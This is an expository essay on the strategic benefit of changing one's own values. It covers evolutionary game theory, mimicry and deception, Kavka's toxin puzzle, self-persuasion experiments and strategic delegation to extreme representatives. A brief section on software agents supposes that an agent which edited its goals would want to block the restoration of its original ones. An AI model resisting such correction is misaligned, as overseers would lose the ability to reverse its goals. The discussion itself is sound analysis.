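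This example is a case of a general model by Helmut Bester and Werner Güth (1998), which replaces 0.8 with a number *c* that measures how much one person's effort adds to the value of the other's. The stable preferences give the other person's payoff a weight of *c*/2 and one's own a weight of 1 − *c*/2. Generous people succeed here because selfish people treat them better than other selfish people. As Alger and Weibull stress, their success doesn't depend on meeting each other, since the first generous people almost never do.

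If *c* is negative, one person's effort makes the other's less worthwhile. Spite then does better than selfishness, as Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov pointed out in 2000. Bester and Güth had concluded that selfishness would survive, but they had not allowed for spite. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives an example of people fishing in the same lake. Two fishers who care only about their own catch each get a payoff of 16. If one of them also dislikes the other's success, with half the weight she gives her own, she fishes harder, which makes the other hold back. She gets 16.02 and the other gets 14.98. Two fishers with her preferences get only 14.8 each. Bester and Güth's formula gives a milder stable degree of spite, with a weight of one-fifth.

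It can pay to want to do more, or less, than self-interest alone would lead you to do. Which one pays depends on whether the other person's action helps or harms you, and on whether he does more or less when you do more. The textbook authors help each other, and each does more when the other does. The quarry owners harm each other, and each does less when the other does more. In both cases it pays to want to do more, which makes an author generous and a quarry owner aggressive. If rivals harm each other but match each other's moves, it pays to want to do less. For example, two shopkeepers who answer every advertisement with another could each gain by coming to dislike advertising.

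Alger and Weibull suggest that these differences may have shaped human kindness. Hunting big game takes teamwork, so one hunter's effort makes another's more valuable. Gathering berries doesn't need teamwork, and where food is scarce, one person's picking leaves less for others. Selection could therefore have sustained more altruism among hunters than among gatherers. The models show only that this could have happened.

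### Fair shares and hard bargains

In the *ultimatum game*, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer. But in experiments, many proposers offer fair shares, and responders regularly reject unfair ones. Huck and Oechssler (1998) give an evolutionary explanation in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Fair Allocations*. They prove that a taste for punishing unfair offers succeeds in small groups, even when the players are anonymous. Proposers then almost always offer an equal split, out of fear of rejection rather than concern for fairness.

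Group size probably matters because one more punisher in a small group noticeably raises the risk of rejection, which gives proposers a reason to offer more even if they don't know who the punisher is. In a large population, one punisher has no noticeable effect on offers and loses money with every rejection. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) finds that selection eliminates toughness in the ultimatum game unless proposers can directly observe that a responder is committed to rejecting low offers. In a different game, where both sides make demands, toughness survives and can waste almost everything there is to divide.

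Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, study people who become tougher when they have to stand up to somebody. They cite experiments in which people overvalue what they own and take a self-serving view of what they are owed. If the other side can see this toughness and adjusts to it, the tough bargainer may do better materially. They show that selection leads to moderate toughness for an important class of bargaining procedures.

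An example shows why the toughness might be moderate. Suppose a woman sells bicycles that are worthless to her. Each is worth between 0 and 400 dollars to the buyer she meets, with every amount equally likely. Both can see how much the other values the bicycle, and they agree on a price halfway between. She earns an average of 100 dollars per buyer she meets. If she becomes attached to her bicycles and feels that each is worth 133 dollars, a third of the buyers leave without one, but the rest pay more, and her average rises to 133 dollars. If she felt that each was worth 300 dollars, her average would be 81 dollars, because only one buyer in four would buy.

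Buyers can become tougher too, by coming to like bicycles less. If selection works on both sides, sellers end up overvaluing a bicycle by 100 dollars and buyers undervaluing it by 100 dollars. Half the possible sales then fall through, and each side's average gain per meeting drops from the original 100 dollars to 75. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) finds the same trade-off in a model of international conflict, where irrational toughness brings better bargains but also more wasteful conflict.

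### When preferences are hidden

Most of these advantages disappear if others can't see the preferences behind them. Suppose the first quarry owner values output at 1/4, but her rival thinks she cares only about profit. He produces 1/3, she produces 11/24, and her profit falls from 0.111 to 0.095 because he doesn't cut his output in response to her preference.

Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, and separately Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo, studied this case in 2001. When preferences are hidden and people meet at random in a large population, everyone faces the same mix of behaviour, whatever their preferences. The people who do best are therefore those who respond to that mix as if they cared only about the material payoff. The population may still contain people with other preferences, but only if those preferences lead to the same behaviour.

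Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) compared hidden and visible preferences in games with two players and a limited number of actions. If preferences are hidden, people in a stable population behave as though they cared only about material payoffs. If preferences are visible, behaviour can be stable only if it is *efficient*, meaning that no other behaviour would give a higher payoff if everyone adopted it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, each player does better by defecting, though both would do better if both cooperated. A population of selfish people always defects. But newcomers who enjoy cooperating with each other, and defect against everyone else, get the benefits of cooperation without being exploited.

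Which preferences selection favours depends on which ones can arise. The quarry owners could differ only in how much they valued output, and visible preferences made them poorer. Dekel and his co-authors let people hold any preferences over the outcomes, including ones that lead them to treat different opponents differently, and visible preferences then lead to efficiency.

Selection can favour these preferences even when people only sometimes see each other's. If the quarry owners see each other's preferences in half of their meetings, selection leads them to value output at about 0.105 instead of 0.2. If they see them in one meeting out of ten, the figure is about 0.02. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel find similar results when people see preferences with some error, or can signal them at some loss to themselves. Dekel and his co-authors find that even a small chance of seeing an opponent's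 preferences perfectly can make otherwise stable behaviour unstable. But *A note on evolution of preferences* shows that this does not happen if what people see is almost uninformative, however often they see it.

Preferences other than self-interest can spread even when hidden, if people who share them meet more often than they would by chance, as relatives do. Alger and Weibull find that selection then favours people who give some weight to what would happen if others acted as they do. The more often people with the same preferences meet, the greater this weight. So evidence that people are kind or principled doesn't show that these traits evolved because they worked as commitments.

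### Mimics

Nobody can observe another person's preferences directly, so people have to infer them from behaviour, as Robson and Robalino (2025) note in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. This can sometimes be enough for a preference to work as a commitment. If the quarry owner's rival knows nothing about her pride but sees how much gravel she sells each month, he will cut back, and her output will gradually approach 1/2 and his 1/4. But he would also cut back if she wanted only profit and overproduced for a while to make him do so.

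Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, considers mimicry the main difficulty with the indirect evolutionary approach. If a visible preference works as a commitment, an individual would do even better by appearing to have it while caring only about the material payoff. Suppose every quarry owner values output at 1/5 and produces 2/5. An owner who looks like the others but wants only profit will face a rival who produces 2/5, so she can produce 3/10 and earn 0.09, while the others earn 0.08 against each other. Such mimics spread, and as they do, the outward signs of pride become less informative. Samuelson concludes that a proper model must let both preferences and the signals of preferences evolve, and that "all bets are off" once both can.

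Frank had argued that emotions are hard to fake. If so, mimics lose something by faking them, and sincere people can keep their advantage as long as that loss exceeds what a mimic gains. For the quarry owner, the gain is only 0.01, so even a modest loss would be enough. The objection is more serious where acting on the preference means a large loss, as it does for someone who has to reject offers or start fights.

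Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, let the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. People can give up some material payoff to become more sophisticated, and in some meetings the more sophisticated person can deceive the other about his or her own preferences and intentions. In the remaining meetings, people see each other's preferences. Heller and Mohlin find that if everyone always acts the same way, that behaviour is stable essentially only if it is efficient and nobody could get a higher material payoff by being the only one to act differently. Everyone then has the same ability to deceive. In other stable populations, behaviour varies and people differ in how well they deceive.

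The proud quarry owners fail both tests. Each could earn more by producing less than 2/5 if the other's output stayed the same, and each would earn 1/8 if both produced 1/4. If Heller and Mohlin's result carries over to games like this one, a population of such owners would not last once some of them learned to deceive.

### When a rule reads the preferences

An aggregation rule that takes people's actual values as input can distinguish mimics from people who really hold those values, so Samuelson's objection does not apply to it. But the quarry owner's commitment helped her only because her rival could see what she wanted and would cut back in response. A rule has no interests that she could threaten. It responds to her values as its designers specified, which may or may not help her.

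If the rule responds smoothly, the argument about small distortions also applies. Carla, who wants the café to reinvest 0.9 of its profit, can move the average by a third of any change in her ideal point, so her gain is proportional to the change. Her later loss from making private decisions by her adopted values grows with the square of the change, because she starts from what was best for her and small departures from that do little harm. Halving the change halves her gain but cuts her loss to a quarter. Some small change is therefore worthwhile unless the effort of making it outweighs the gain.

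Carla still has nothing to gain under the median, which is consistent with Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel's theorem. The theorem covers almost every game, but every strategy-proof rule is an exception, and a designer can deliberately choose one.

A rule that reads people's values also doesn't make them visible to others, which matters when others can change their own values in response. When Ann and Bob chose among four options under range normalisation, each could expect 0.75 if neither changed their values. If Ann turned against Bob's preferred compromise and he saw it, he did better to keep his values, and she got 0.9. If the rule instead reads both sets of values in secret, Ann's change can't deter Bob from making his. The only equilibrium in which they are equally likely to change has each changing with probability 0.6. Both then change 36 per cent of the time, and each can expect 0.66.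 Keeping values secret therefore creates a risk that both will change, while publishing them before the rule is applied would give Ann the advantage of moving first.

Selection could also act on values under such a rule, even if nobody changed theirs on purpose. If a community used the rule every year to allocate land or money, people whose values carried more weight would get more, and others might imitate them or their children might inherit their outlook. A rule used only once would not have this effect, but it would still apply to values that selection had already shaped, including any toughness or spite that helped people's ancestors in bargaining. A person born with such values may gain weight from them without changing them, and has no earlier values by which to measure the gain.

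## Whether people can change their own values on purpose

Ruth would gain by finding lakes dreary, and Carla would gain by wanting every penny reinvested. Unlike someone who has always been stubborn, they would have to change themselves, and so far we have mostly assumed that they could. Anyone who has tried to stop wanting something will have doubts about this.

### Learning which preferences work

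In *Strategic Choice of Preferences*, a 2010 working paper, Wolpert, Jamison and colleagues argue that people change the preferences they act on all the time, usually without noticing. A shop assistant who finds that customers are kinder when she is cheerful may, after some years, be cheerful at work out of habit. The researchers call the preferences a person acts on in a given situation a *persona*, and distinguish them from the underlying preferences she uses to judge the results. In the version published in 2011, Wolpert and colleagues write that people learn over a lifetime, "perhaps subconsciously", which personas best serve their underlying preferences.

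In the model's first stage, each person adopts a persona from a short list, and the others see which one it is. In the second stage, everyone acts on their personas, and their actions form an equilibrium for people with the personas' preferences. A person's best persona is the one that leads to the best outcome by their underlying preferences, once the others have responded to it.

In similar evolutionary models, selection over generations plays the role that learning within one lifetime plays here. Wolpert and colleagues argue that if people can't help revealing what they want, as those models require, an individual would sooner or later learn to exploit this. Their model is also easier to solve, because choosing a persona from a short list is an ordinary game, which always has an equilibrium, whereas an evolutionary process may never stabilize.

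The main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two neighbours share a drain, and each can help clear it or shirk. Each gets 45 if both help and 35 if both shirk. If only one helps, the helper gets nothing and the shirker gets 60, so two selfish neighbours both shirk.

Now let each of them choose between a selfish persona and a charitable one, which cares equally about both neighbours' payoffs. Two charitable neighbours can both help, since shirking would lower the average payoff from 45 to 30. A charitable neighbour who faces a selfish one expects him to shirk, and shirks as well, because the average is 35 if both shirk and only 30 if he helps alone. He therefore loses nothing by being charitable, and he gains 10 if the other is charitable too. Both have a selfish reason to become charitable. (Two charitable neighbours might also get stuck shirking. The researchers assume that people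 expect the better outcome.)

A fine for shirking can destroy this cooperation. The table shows each neighbour's payoff, measured by his underlying preferences, with and without a fine of 12.

| Personas | No fine | Fine of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 35, 35 | 23, 23 |
| First selfish, second charitable | 35, 35 | 48, 0 |
| Both charitable | 45, 45 | 45, 45 |

With the fine, a charitable neighbour who faces a shirker prefers to help, because the average is 24 if he helps and 23 if he doesn't. This makes him easy to exploit, so each neighbour does better by being selfish, whatever the other does. Both end up with 23.

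Wolpert and colleagues also find that cooperation is more fragile when the gains from it are larger. With no fine, if each neighbour got 31 instead of 35 when both shirked, cooperation would gain each of them 14 instead of 10. But a charitable neighbour would then prefer shirking to helping a shirker by only 1 instead of 5, so a small misjudgement of the payoffs could leave him open to exploitation.

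Their other main example is the *traveler's dilemma*. An airline has destroyed two travellers' identical antiques, and asks each to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 101. It pays both the lower claim, with 2 dollars added for whoever made it and 2 dollars deducted for the other. Since each traveller gets more by claiming slightly less than the other, the only equilibrium is for both to claim 2. Yet people who play for real money, including game theorists, tend to claim close to 101.

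Here a traveller can adopt only two personas, one rational and one that picks a claim at random. Two rational travellers get 2 dollars each. If one is rational and the other random, the rational one claims 97 or 98 and expects 49.6 dollars, while the random one expects 53.3. Two random travellers expect 34.8 each. Each traveller therefore does better with the persona the other has not chosen, which gives two equilibria. In a third, each is random 78 per cent of the time.

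Wolpert and colleagues average the three equilibria and find mostly high claims, which they regard as agreeing with the experiments. The agreement is loose, since about 30 per cent of the claims in this average are below 50 dollars. Stronger evidence for the model is that it predicts lower claims when the bonus and penalty are larger, as experimenters have found. But picking numbers at random is not really a set of values, so this example is little evidence about whether Ruth could learn to dislike lakes.

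### What the persona model takes for granted

In the persona model, as in most of the evolutionary ones, people have a reason to adopt different preferences only if others can see those preferences. Wolpert and colleagues think honest display comes naturally, because people who act a certain way begin to feel that way and because, as Frank argued, emotions are hard to fake. They also think a deliberately contrived persona works mainly on small children, as when an adult plays dumb in a game, and that adults usually see through it.

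Other evidence makes this look optimistic. *Why Don't People Lie More?* describes an experiment in which viewers believed 56 per cent of truthful videos and 52 per cent of false ones. Strangers who can barely tell a lie from the truth may be no better at spotting a false persona.

People who deal with each other repeatedly can use past behavior to judge what the other will do. In one of the researchers' examples, two players interact for two rounds. They can't see each other's personas, which stay the same in both rounds. A player who keeps her original preferences gets 6 in the first round, but the other player then knows what to expect and holds her to 1 in the second. If she adopts preferences that work against her own payoff, she gets 5 in both rounds, because her first move shows that it is safe to cooperate with her.

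An aggregation rule that reads actual values would remove the problem of signalling, but the model also assumes that people can adopt the personas on the list. Wolpert and colleagues don't explain where the list comes from, though its contents greatly affect the results. If it includes not caring about anything, a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. They expect real lists to be short, since working out the best persona for every situation would take too much thought. A person may instead settle on one broad trait, such as generosity, and apply it everywhere. Someone who became inflexible to influence a vote might then be inflexible with her children too.

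### The toxin puzzle

The shop assistant gradually became cheerful without intending to. Ruth, however, would have to acquire her distaste in order to benefit from it, and there is a philosophical reason to doubt that anyone can do this simply by deciding to.

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, which will be in your account hours before you would drink it.

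If your plan at midnight is to collect the money and then leave the toxin alone, you don't intend to drink it. You could instead decide that you really will drink it, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. But you know that by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and that drinking can't affect this. So you can foresee at midnight that you will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to do so.

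Kavka concludes that intentions are "only partly volitional". Reasons for acting constrain what we can intend, much as evidence constrains what we can believe. The million dollars is a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but not a reason to drink it. According to *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely, though not universally, agree that ordinary rational people could not form the intention just by deciding to.

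Kavka's scanner works like a rule that reads actual values, since it rewards a state of mind regardless of what people say about it. Similarly, the prospect of going to the sea gives Ruth a reason to want to find lakes dreary, but it doesn't make any lake drearier. In one way a taste is even harder to change than an intention. Once you have a good reason to drink the toxin, you can intend to drink it, but Ruth could accept every argument against lakes and still like them.

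But Kavka makes the puzzle difficult by ruling out most of the ways around it. The billionaire's contract forbids you to promise someone that you will drink, to hire a hitman to kill you if you don't, or to have a hypnotist implant the intention. Otherwise, any of these might win you the money. An aggregation rule doesn't forbid such methods unless its designers add that restriction.

Some of these methods would work better than others on Ruth's values. The promise and the hitman give you a new reason to drink, as the house buyer's bet in Schelling's example gave him a new reason to walk away. Ruth could bet a large sum that she won't go to the lake. This would change which holiday she prefers on balance, but she would still count as liking lakes under a rule based on how much she enjoys each place, apart from any bets. She would need something like the hypnotist to change how much she enjoys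 lakes.

### Cultivating a value indirectly

People have less dramatic ways to influence what they want. The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal advised unbelievers who wanted faith to act like believers, taking holy water and having masses said, until they came to believe. Ruth could similarly spend a few wet weekends at a lake, make friends with sea sailors who make fun of lakes, and think of midges whenever she remembers a pleasant swim. She doesn't need to dislike lakes already to take any of these steps. She can take each one because she wants its effect, so the toxin puzzle does not arise.

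The philosopher Jon Elster discussed the limits of deliberate attempts to change one's own values or beliefs in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) and *Sour Grapes* (1983). He argued that some states of mind come about only as by-products of doing something else, and that trying to produce them gets in the way. An insomniac who concentrates on falling asleep stays awake, and someone who tries hard to be spontaneous fails. Indirect methods can help, but he argued that a plan to acquire a belief has to include forgetting the plan, because a person who remembers that she took up a belief for its benefits has no reason to think it true.

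This last condition seems weaker for tastes than for moral convictions. A man who learns to like opera to please his wife can remember why he started and still enjoy it, because enjoyment can't be true or false. But if Carla came to believe that a decent business owner must reinvest everything, and then recalled that she had cultivated the belief to shift an average, she would have a reason to distrust it.

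Elster also compared deliberately planning one's character with the unconscious process in the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He thought that people who shape their desires on purpose would tend to think better of what they can have, while the unconscious process makes people think worse of what they can't have. Ruth is attempting neither, because she wants to think worse of a holiday that she could easily have, and ordinary disappointment won't help her do it.

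Indirect methods are also slow and imprecise. Ben, who had to move his ideal point from 0.5 to exactly 0.4, could hardly do it by choosing his friends. These methods suit someone who only needs to become more extreme, has years to do it and doesn't much mind exactly how extreme she becomes.

### Experiments on self-persuasion

Psychologists and economists have tested a related idea, that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) argues that this tendency evolved because someone who believes what he says shows none of the signs of lying. If this is right, we would expect people who stand to gain by persuading others to persuade themselves first.

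Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) tested this in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, 306 online participants had to write a speech about a fictional man named Mark, with a bonus that depended on how convincing it was. Some had to present him as likable, some as unlikable, and the rest could describe him as they found him. To learn about him, they watched a series of short videos and could stop whenever they liked. Some participants saw videos that began with good deeds, such as returning a wallet, and moved towards bad ones, such as punching a friend. Others saw them in the reverse order.

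Participants who had to make Mark likable stopped watching sooner if the flattering videos came first. They then thought better of him, and other people found their speeches more convincing. Those who had to make him unlikable stopped sooner if the unflattering videos came first, and they then thought worse of him and were also more convincing. Smith and colleagues conclude that participants were more persuasive because they had convinced themselves. But stopping early also left participants with mostly one-sided material, which might make a speech more convincing whatever its writer believes.

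Soldà (2020) reports a similar pattern in how people judge their own abilities. Participants were more likely to overestimate their test results if they expected to have to persuade others that they had done well. They also looked for feedback in ways that made good news more likely, and the extra confidence made them more persuasive.

The most informative study is a field study, *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), which surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Organisers randomly assigned debaters to argue for or against a motion and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Because the assignment was random, any difference between the two sides after those 15 minutes must come from the task of arguing.

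The researchers measured three things just before each debate. First, debaters estimated how likely it was that certain factual claims, each helpful to one side, were true. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, for example, one claim was that more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the EU's passport-free travel area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Second, debaters estimated how likely one side was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. Accurate answers to both questions improved a debater's chance of a cash prize. Third, debaters chose one of nine ways to divide money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

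A gap of about 7 percentage points had opened between the two sides on the factual questions, with each side favouring the answers that suited it. The gap was about 6 points on the question of which side would win elsewhere. Donations differed by only a tenth of one step on the nine-step scale, which could easily be chance. *Self-Persuasion* (2019), an earlier version covering only the first two competitions, had reported a shift in donations, but the two later competitions, held online, showed none. The researchers suspect that the online debaters hurried through the donation question, which was the last and most complicated.

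After an hour of hearing both sides, the gaps were about 5 points on the facts and 8 on the chances of winning. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no detectable difference. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about the facts, but not about their side's chances. The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in comparable laboratory studies. Debaters who agreed more with their assigned side scored higher, which fits the idea that conviction is useful.

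It is less clear that anyone was deceiving themselves. *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People* (Zhang and Rand, 2024) tests whether self-deception is the right explanation. A debater who spends 15 minutes looking for arguments on one side will find more for that side, and may honestly forget to allow for her one-sided search. Schwardmann and colleagues found that such searching explains part of the effect.

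All these experiments concern beliefs and attitudes, not deep values, and nobody in them came to care about different things. Donations came closest to measuring what people want, and they changed least. But 15 minutes is a short time, and nobody was trying to change. The experiments suggest that arguing for a position and attending to one side of the evidence will shift a person's views slightly, even if the person hasn't decided to change them. Carla could use this by volunteering to write the case for reinvestment every year. She might come to expect more from reinvestment, and her ideal share would then rise even if what she ultimately wanted from the café stayed the same.

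### Changing back afterwards

Someone who needs extreme values only for a single decision might hope to lose them the next day. In the toxin puzzle, planning to change your mind shows that you never intended to drink the toxin. But you can want something while planning to stop wanting it. A man can badly want a cigarette tonight although he has booked a hypnotist for Monday to make him stop. So a plan to lose a value doesn't show that the value is absent now.

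The plan is hard to carry out. If Ruth has made herself dislike lakes, she needn't object to liking them again, since she would only be gaining a pleasure. But Carla would no longer want her old values back, and she would cancel an appointment with the hypnotist if she could. If she were happy to keep the appointment, a careful scanner might conclude that her new value concerned only this year's decision, or that she hadn't really adopted it.

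An arrangement that she can't cancel would solve this, but whether the arrangement also undoes her advantage depends on what the new values were for. If everyone's values are measured only once and nobody can reopen the decision, what Carla wants afterwards doesn't affect the result. In bargaining, though, the other side may be able to wait. Suppose Ann really comes to insist on 0.6 of the cake, Bob can see this, and each month of delay shrinks the cake by 5 per cent. Bob can give in and take 0.4 now. But if he knows that Ann's old values will return in four months, and that they would then split what is left equally, he can expect 0.41 by waiting. So he waits, and Ann also gets 0.41, less than the 0.5 she could have had at the start. If her old values were due back in five months, waiting would bring Bob only 0.39, and he would give in at once.

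Ann could avoid this by arranging for her old values to return only once she and Bob have agreed. Bob would then gain nothing by waiting. But if her new self dreads changing back, she has a reason never to agree, and may turn down the offer she changed herself to get.

People have little control over when their values change. Wolpert and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rejected low offers in the ultimatum game far more often when they had to answer quickly than when they had more time. They take this to show that people can, with time and effort, drop the persona of someone who refuses unfair treatment. A negotiator who has worked herself into a fury may find that it fades over lunch. But someone who has spent ten years cultivating a conviction among people who share it may have nobody left to help her abandon it. Appointing a representative who already has the desired values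 avoids both dangers, because the person making the appointment keeps her own values.

### Agents that can edit their aims

A software agent whose program states its goals explicitly would have few of these problems. It would not need a reason to find lakes dreary, or years of bad weekends. It could replace the number 0.6 with 0.1, and the toxin puzzle would be no obstacle, because overwriting a number is an action like any other. Unlike Ben, it could also hit a target exactly. Because changing a value would take such an agent no more effort than lying about it, a rule that uses actual values would lose its main advantage over one that relies on reports.

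Changing back would also be easier, though not automatic. The agent could save a copy of its original goals and set a timer to restore them. Once its goals had changed, it would have the same reason as Carla to interfere, so the timer would have to be out of its reach, for example on a computer somebody else controls. The timer's location also affects bargaining. In the cake example, B inspected A's successor and found that its anger was real. If the timer had been part of the successor's program, B would have found that too and could have waited for the anger to end. B would not have found a timer kept elsewhere, and would have given way to a successor that was due to calm down the next day.

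Agents built from neural networks are in between. They contain no list of goals to overwrite, so changing their goals means training them further or altering parts of the network whose effects nobody fully understands. This is faster than changing a person and easier to repeat, but like Ruth's weekends at the lake, it may change more than intended. Unlike a change in a person, it can be reversed exactly if the developer kept a copy of the network from before the training.

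## Choosing representatives more extreme than oneself

Carla might need years to make herself want all of the café's profit reinvested, but she could send a cousin who already wants this to the partners' meeting in her place. If the partners average the shares of profit that attendees want reinvested, the cousin moves the average exactly as Carla would if she had changed her values. He doesn't have to lie, because he already wants full reinvestment, and Carla still judges the result by her original values.

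Economists call choosing a representative more extreme than oneself *strategic delegation*. It is the nearest thing to self-modification that researchers can easily observe, since elections and negotiations show whom people chose to represent them. If people never chose representatives with more extreme values than their own, even when they would gain by it, we would hardly expect them to make the greater effort of changing their own values.

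### Electing someone who wants more

In *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, Besley and Coate (2003) study a legislature that pays for local projects out of common taxes. They argue that sharing the costs creates a conflict of interest between districts, which carries over to their legislators. In one version of the model, the legislators cooperate fully and maximize their combined utility, but the conflict remains because voters choose whose utility goes into the sum.

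Suppose two districts each want a park. When a park has *g* acres, one more acre is worth 10/*g* to the district's residents and costs 1. A district that paid for its own park would build 10 acres. Suppose instead that a joint council builds both parks with a tax that falls equally on the two districts. If the two councillors share their residents' tastes, each park still gets 10 acres. But each district pays only half the cost of its own park, so its residents would like 20 acres, which they can get by electing a councillor who values parks twice as much as they do.

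If one district elects a more extreme councillor, its residents gain 6.9 from the larger park and pay 5 more in tax, while the other district pays 5 more and gets nothing in return. If both do it, each gains 6.9 and pays 10 more, so both are worse off than when they elected people like themselves. Neither district can improve its position by returning to a typical councillor alone, since it would then be 5 worse off than at the start instead of 3.1. The council adds up its members' utilities without adjusting them, so voters can give their own interests more weight by electing someone who values the park more than they do.

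Cost-sharing doesn't always favour enthusiasts. Cheikbossian (2015) finds that strategic delegation under central decision-making can produce too much public spending or too little, depending on how the districts share the costs. Nishimura and Terai (2010), in *Strategic Voting on Environmental Policy Making*, examine countries whose pollution crosses borders, where voters may have reason to support politicians less green than themselves.

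### How the voting rule sets the direction

Theorists long disagreed about which kind of delegate is better. Writers who followed Schelling recommended a reluctant one, who can hold out for better terms because he doesn't much mind if the talks fail. Others, such as Chari, Jones and Marimon (1997), expected voters to prefer an enthusiast, because a majority looking for partners will turn first to whoever is easiest to please. *Strategic delegation and voting rules* (Harstad 2010) shows that either kind can be better, depending largely on how many votes a proposal needs.

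In a simplified version of his model, three towns are considering a shared reservoir worth 30 to each town after costs. Their delegates can agree on payments between towns. Those who make the deal divide the gains so that each of them is equally satisfied, judged by his own values. If two votes are enough, the two keenest delegates make the deal and tax the third town 20. The delegates of towns B and C value the reservoir at 30, as their residents do. The table shows what town A's residents get, by their own values, from three different delegates.

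| Value of the reservoir to A's delegate | All three must agree | Two are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 42 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 on average |
| 33 | 28 | 38.5 |

When all three must agree, the reluctant delegate gets the others to pay his town 12, because the reservoir alone would leave him less satisfied than they are. When two are enough, the others leave him out, and his town pays the tax. A slightly keener delegate is sure of a place in the majority, and his town's share of the tax is worth more than what he concedes by being keener.

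The other towns can do the same. Under unanimity, if all three send delegates who slightly dislike the reservoir, nobody builds it and each town loses 30.

Harstad models a very large number of districts that elect delegates before they know exactly how valuable the project will be. As the required majority grows, districts choose more reluctant delegates, because there are fewer outsiders to tax and more members to share the proceeds. When the majority can take more from outsiders, districts choose less reluctant delegates. Districts also prefer reluctant delegates if coalitions often form for unrelated reasons, because enthusiasm is then less likely to get a delegate into one.

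This complicates an argument for unanimity that Harstad traces to the economist Knut Wicksell (1896). If delegates had the same values as their voters, unanimity would be best in this model, because any smaller majority would ignore the losses of the people it outvotes and approve too many projects. But unanimity leads voters to send delegates who turn down worthwhile projects. The best majority requirement is therefore below unanimity, at a level where the two errors cancel out. At that level, voters still choose delegates somewhat more reluctant than themselves.

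Many observers see the Council of the European Union as more attached to the status quo than the Commission and Parliament. Harstad suggests that the model may explain this, because the Council usually needs unanimity or a large majority, while the other two decide by simple majority. This evidence rests on the institutions' reputations, though, and national ministers might be cautious for other reasons.

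### Voters who expect a coalition

Surveys of voters provide better evidence. Kedar (2005), in *When Moderate Voters Prefer Extreme Parties*, starts from the fact that parties in a coalition have to compromise. In her model, voters expect policy to be an average of the parties' positions, weighted by each party's influence.

Take a voter who places herself at 4 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). A party she is considering has 40 per cent of the influence, and the others together average 6. If the party also stands at 4, policy ends up at 5.2. If it stands at 1, policy ends up at 4, exactly where she wants it. A party at 0 would pull policy too far. With a single-party government there is nothing to offset, and she does best with a party at 4. In general, if she cares only about policy, her ideal position for a party with influence *s* is

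(her own position − the others' combined contribution to policy) ÷ *s*.

The less influence the party has, the further from her own view she wants it to stand.

Kedar assumes that voters also like to support a party that shares their views, and estimates how they weigh this against the party's effect on policy. Her score runs from 0, if voters consider only which way a party pulls policy, to 1, if they consider only how close it is to them. Using surveys from 1987 to 1998, she compared Britain and Canada, where one party usually governs alone, with Norway and the Netherlands, where parties usually share power. Because nobody had asked voters how much influence they expected each party to have, she used three substitute measures.

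| Measure of influence | Netherlands | Norway | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Votes | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Seats and cabinet posts | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Voters in the power-sharing countries put more weight on a party's pull in every comparison except the one between Norway and Canada when votes measure influence. When seats measure influence, the 95 per cent intervals for the Netherlands (0.51 to 0.57) and Britain (0.76 to 0.89) do not overlap, but those for Norway (0.56 to 0.77) and Canada (0.66 to 0.85) do.

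A model in which voters consider only how close a party is to their own views fitted the data significantly worse in all four countries, including Britain, where voters had little coalition bargaining to offset. Kedar argues that this is because opposition parties influence policy by changing the public debate. The estimate could also be picking up some other reason for supporting a distant party.

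The findings also depend on where each voter thinks the parties stand. When Kedar replaced these perceptions with the average placement of each party, the differences between countries showed no systematic pattern. She argues that voters' own perceptions guide their choices, which is reasonable, but the result would be more convincing if it held under both measures. The four countries also differ in many ways besides their coalitions. In *How Diffusion of Power in Parliaments Affects Voter Choice*, Kedar (2005) applies the idea to 14 parliamentary democracies and again reports that the two motives diverge where parties share power.

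Moderates who vote for an extreme candidate may also simply not mind the extremism. *Do Moderate Voters Weigh Candidates' Ideologies?* (Adams, Engstrom and colleagues, 2013) argues from the 2010 US congressional elections that moderate voters give candidates' positions far less weight than existing models assume. This could explain some individual votes, but it doesn't obviously explain the difference between Britain and the Netherlands.

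Voters may also balance one election against another. Kedar cites studies of Germany which found that the party holding the chancellorship systematically lost seats in later state elections, partly because voters wanted a counterweight. Bos and Judd (2026), in *Electoral Competition into Collective Policymaking*, note that majority parties tend to do worse at the polls in many settings, including American state legislatures, and give balancing by moderates as one possible explanation.

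### Experiments with human delegates

Laboratory experiments can compare bargaining with and without a representative, while surveys can't show what voters would have got from a different representative. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic delegation*, used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Some proposers had a delegate make the offer for them, and chose how much the delegate would earn from each possible division. Proposers got a larger share with a delegate than without one, whether using a delegate was required or optional.

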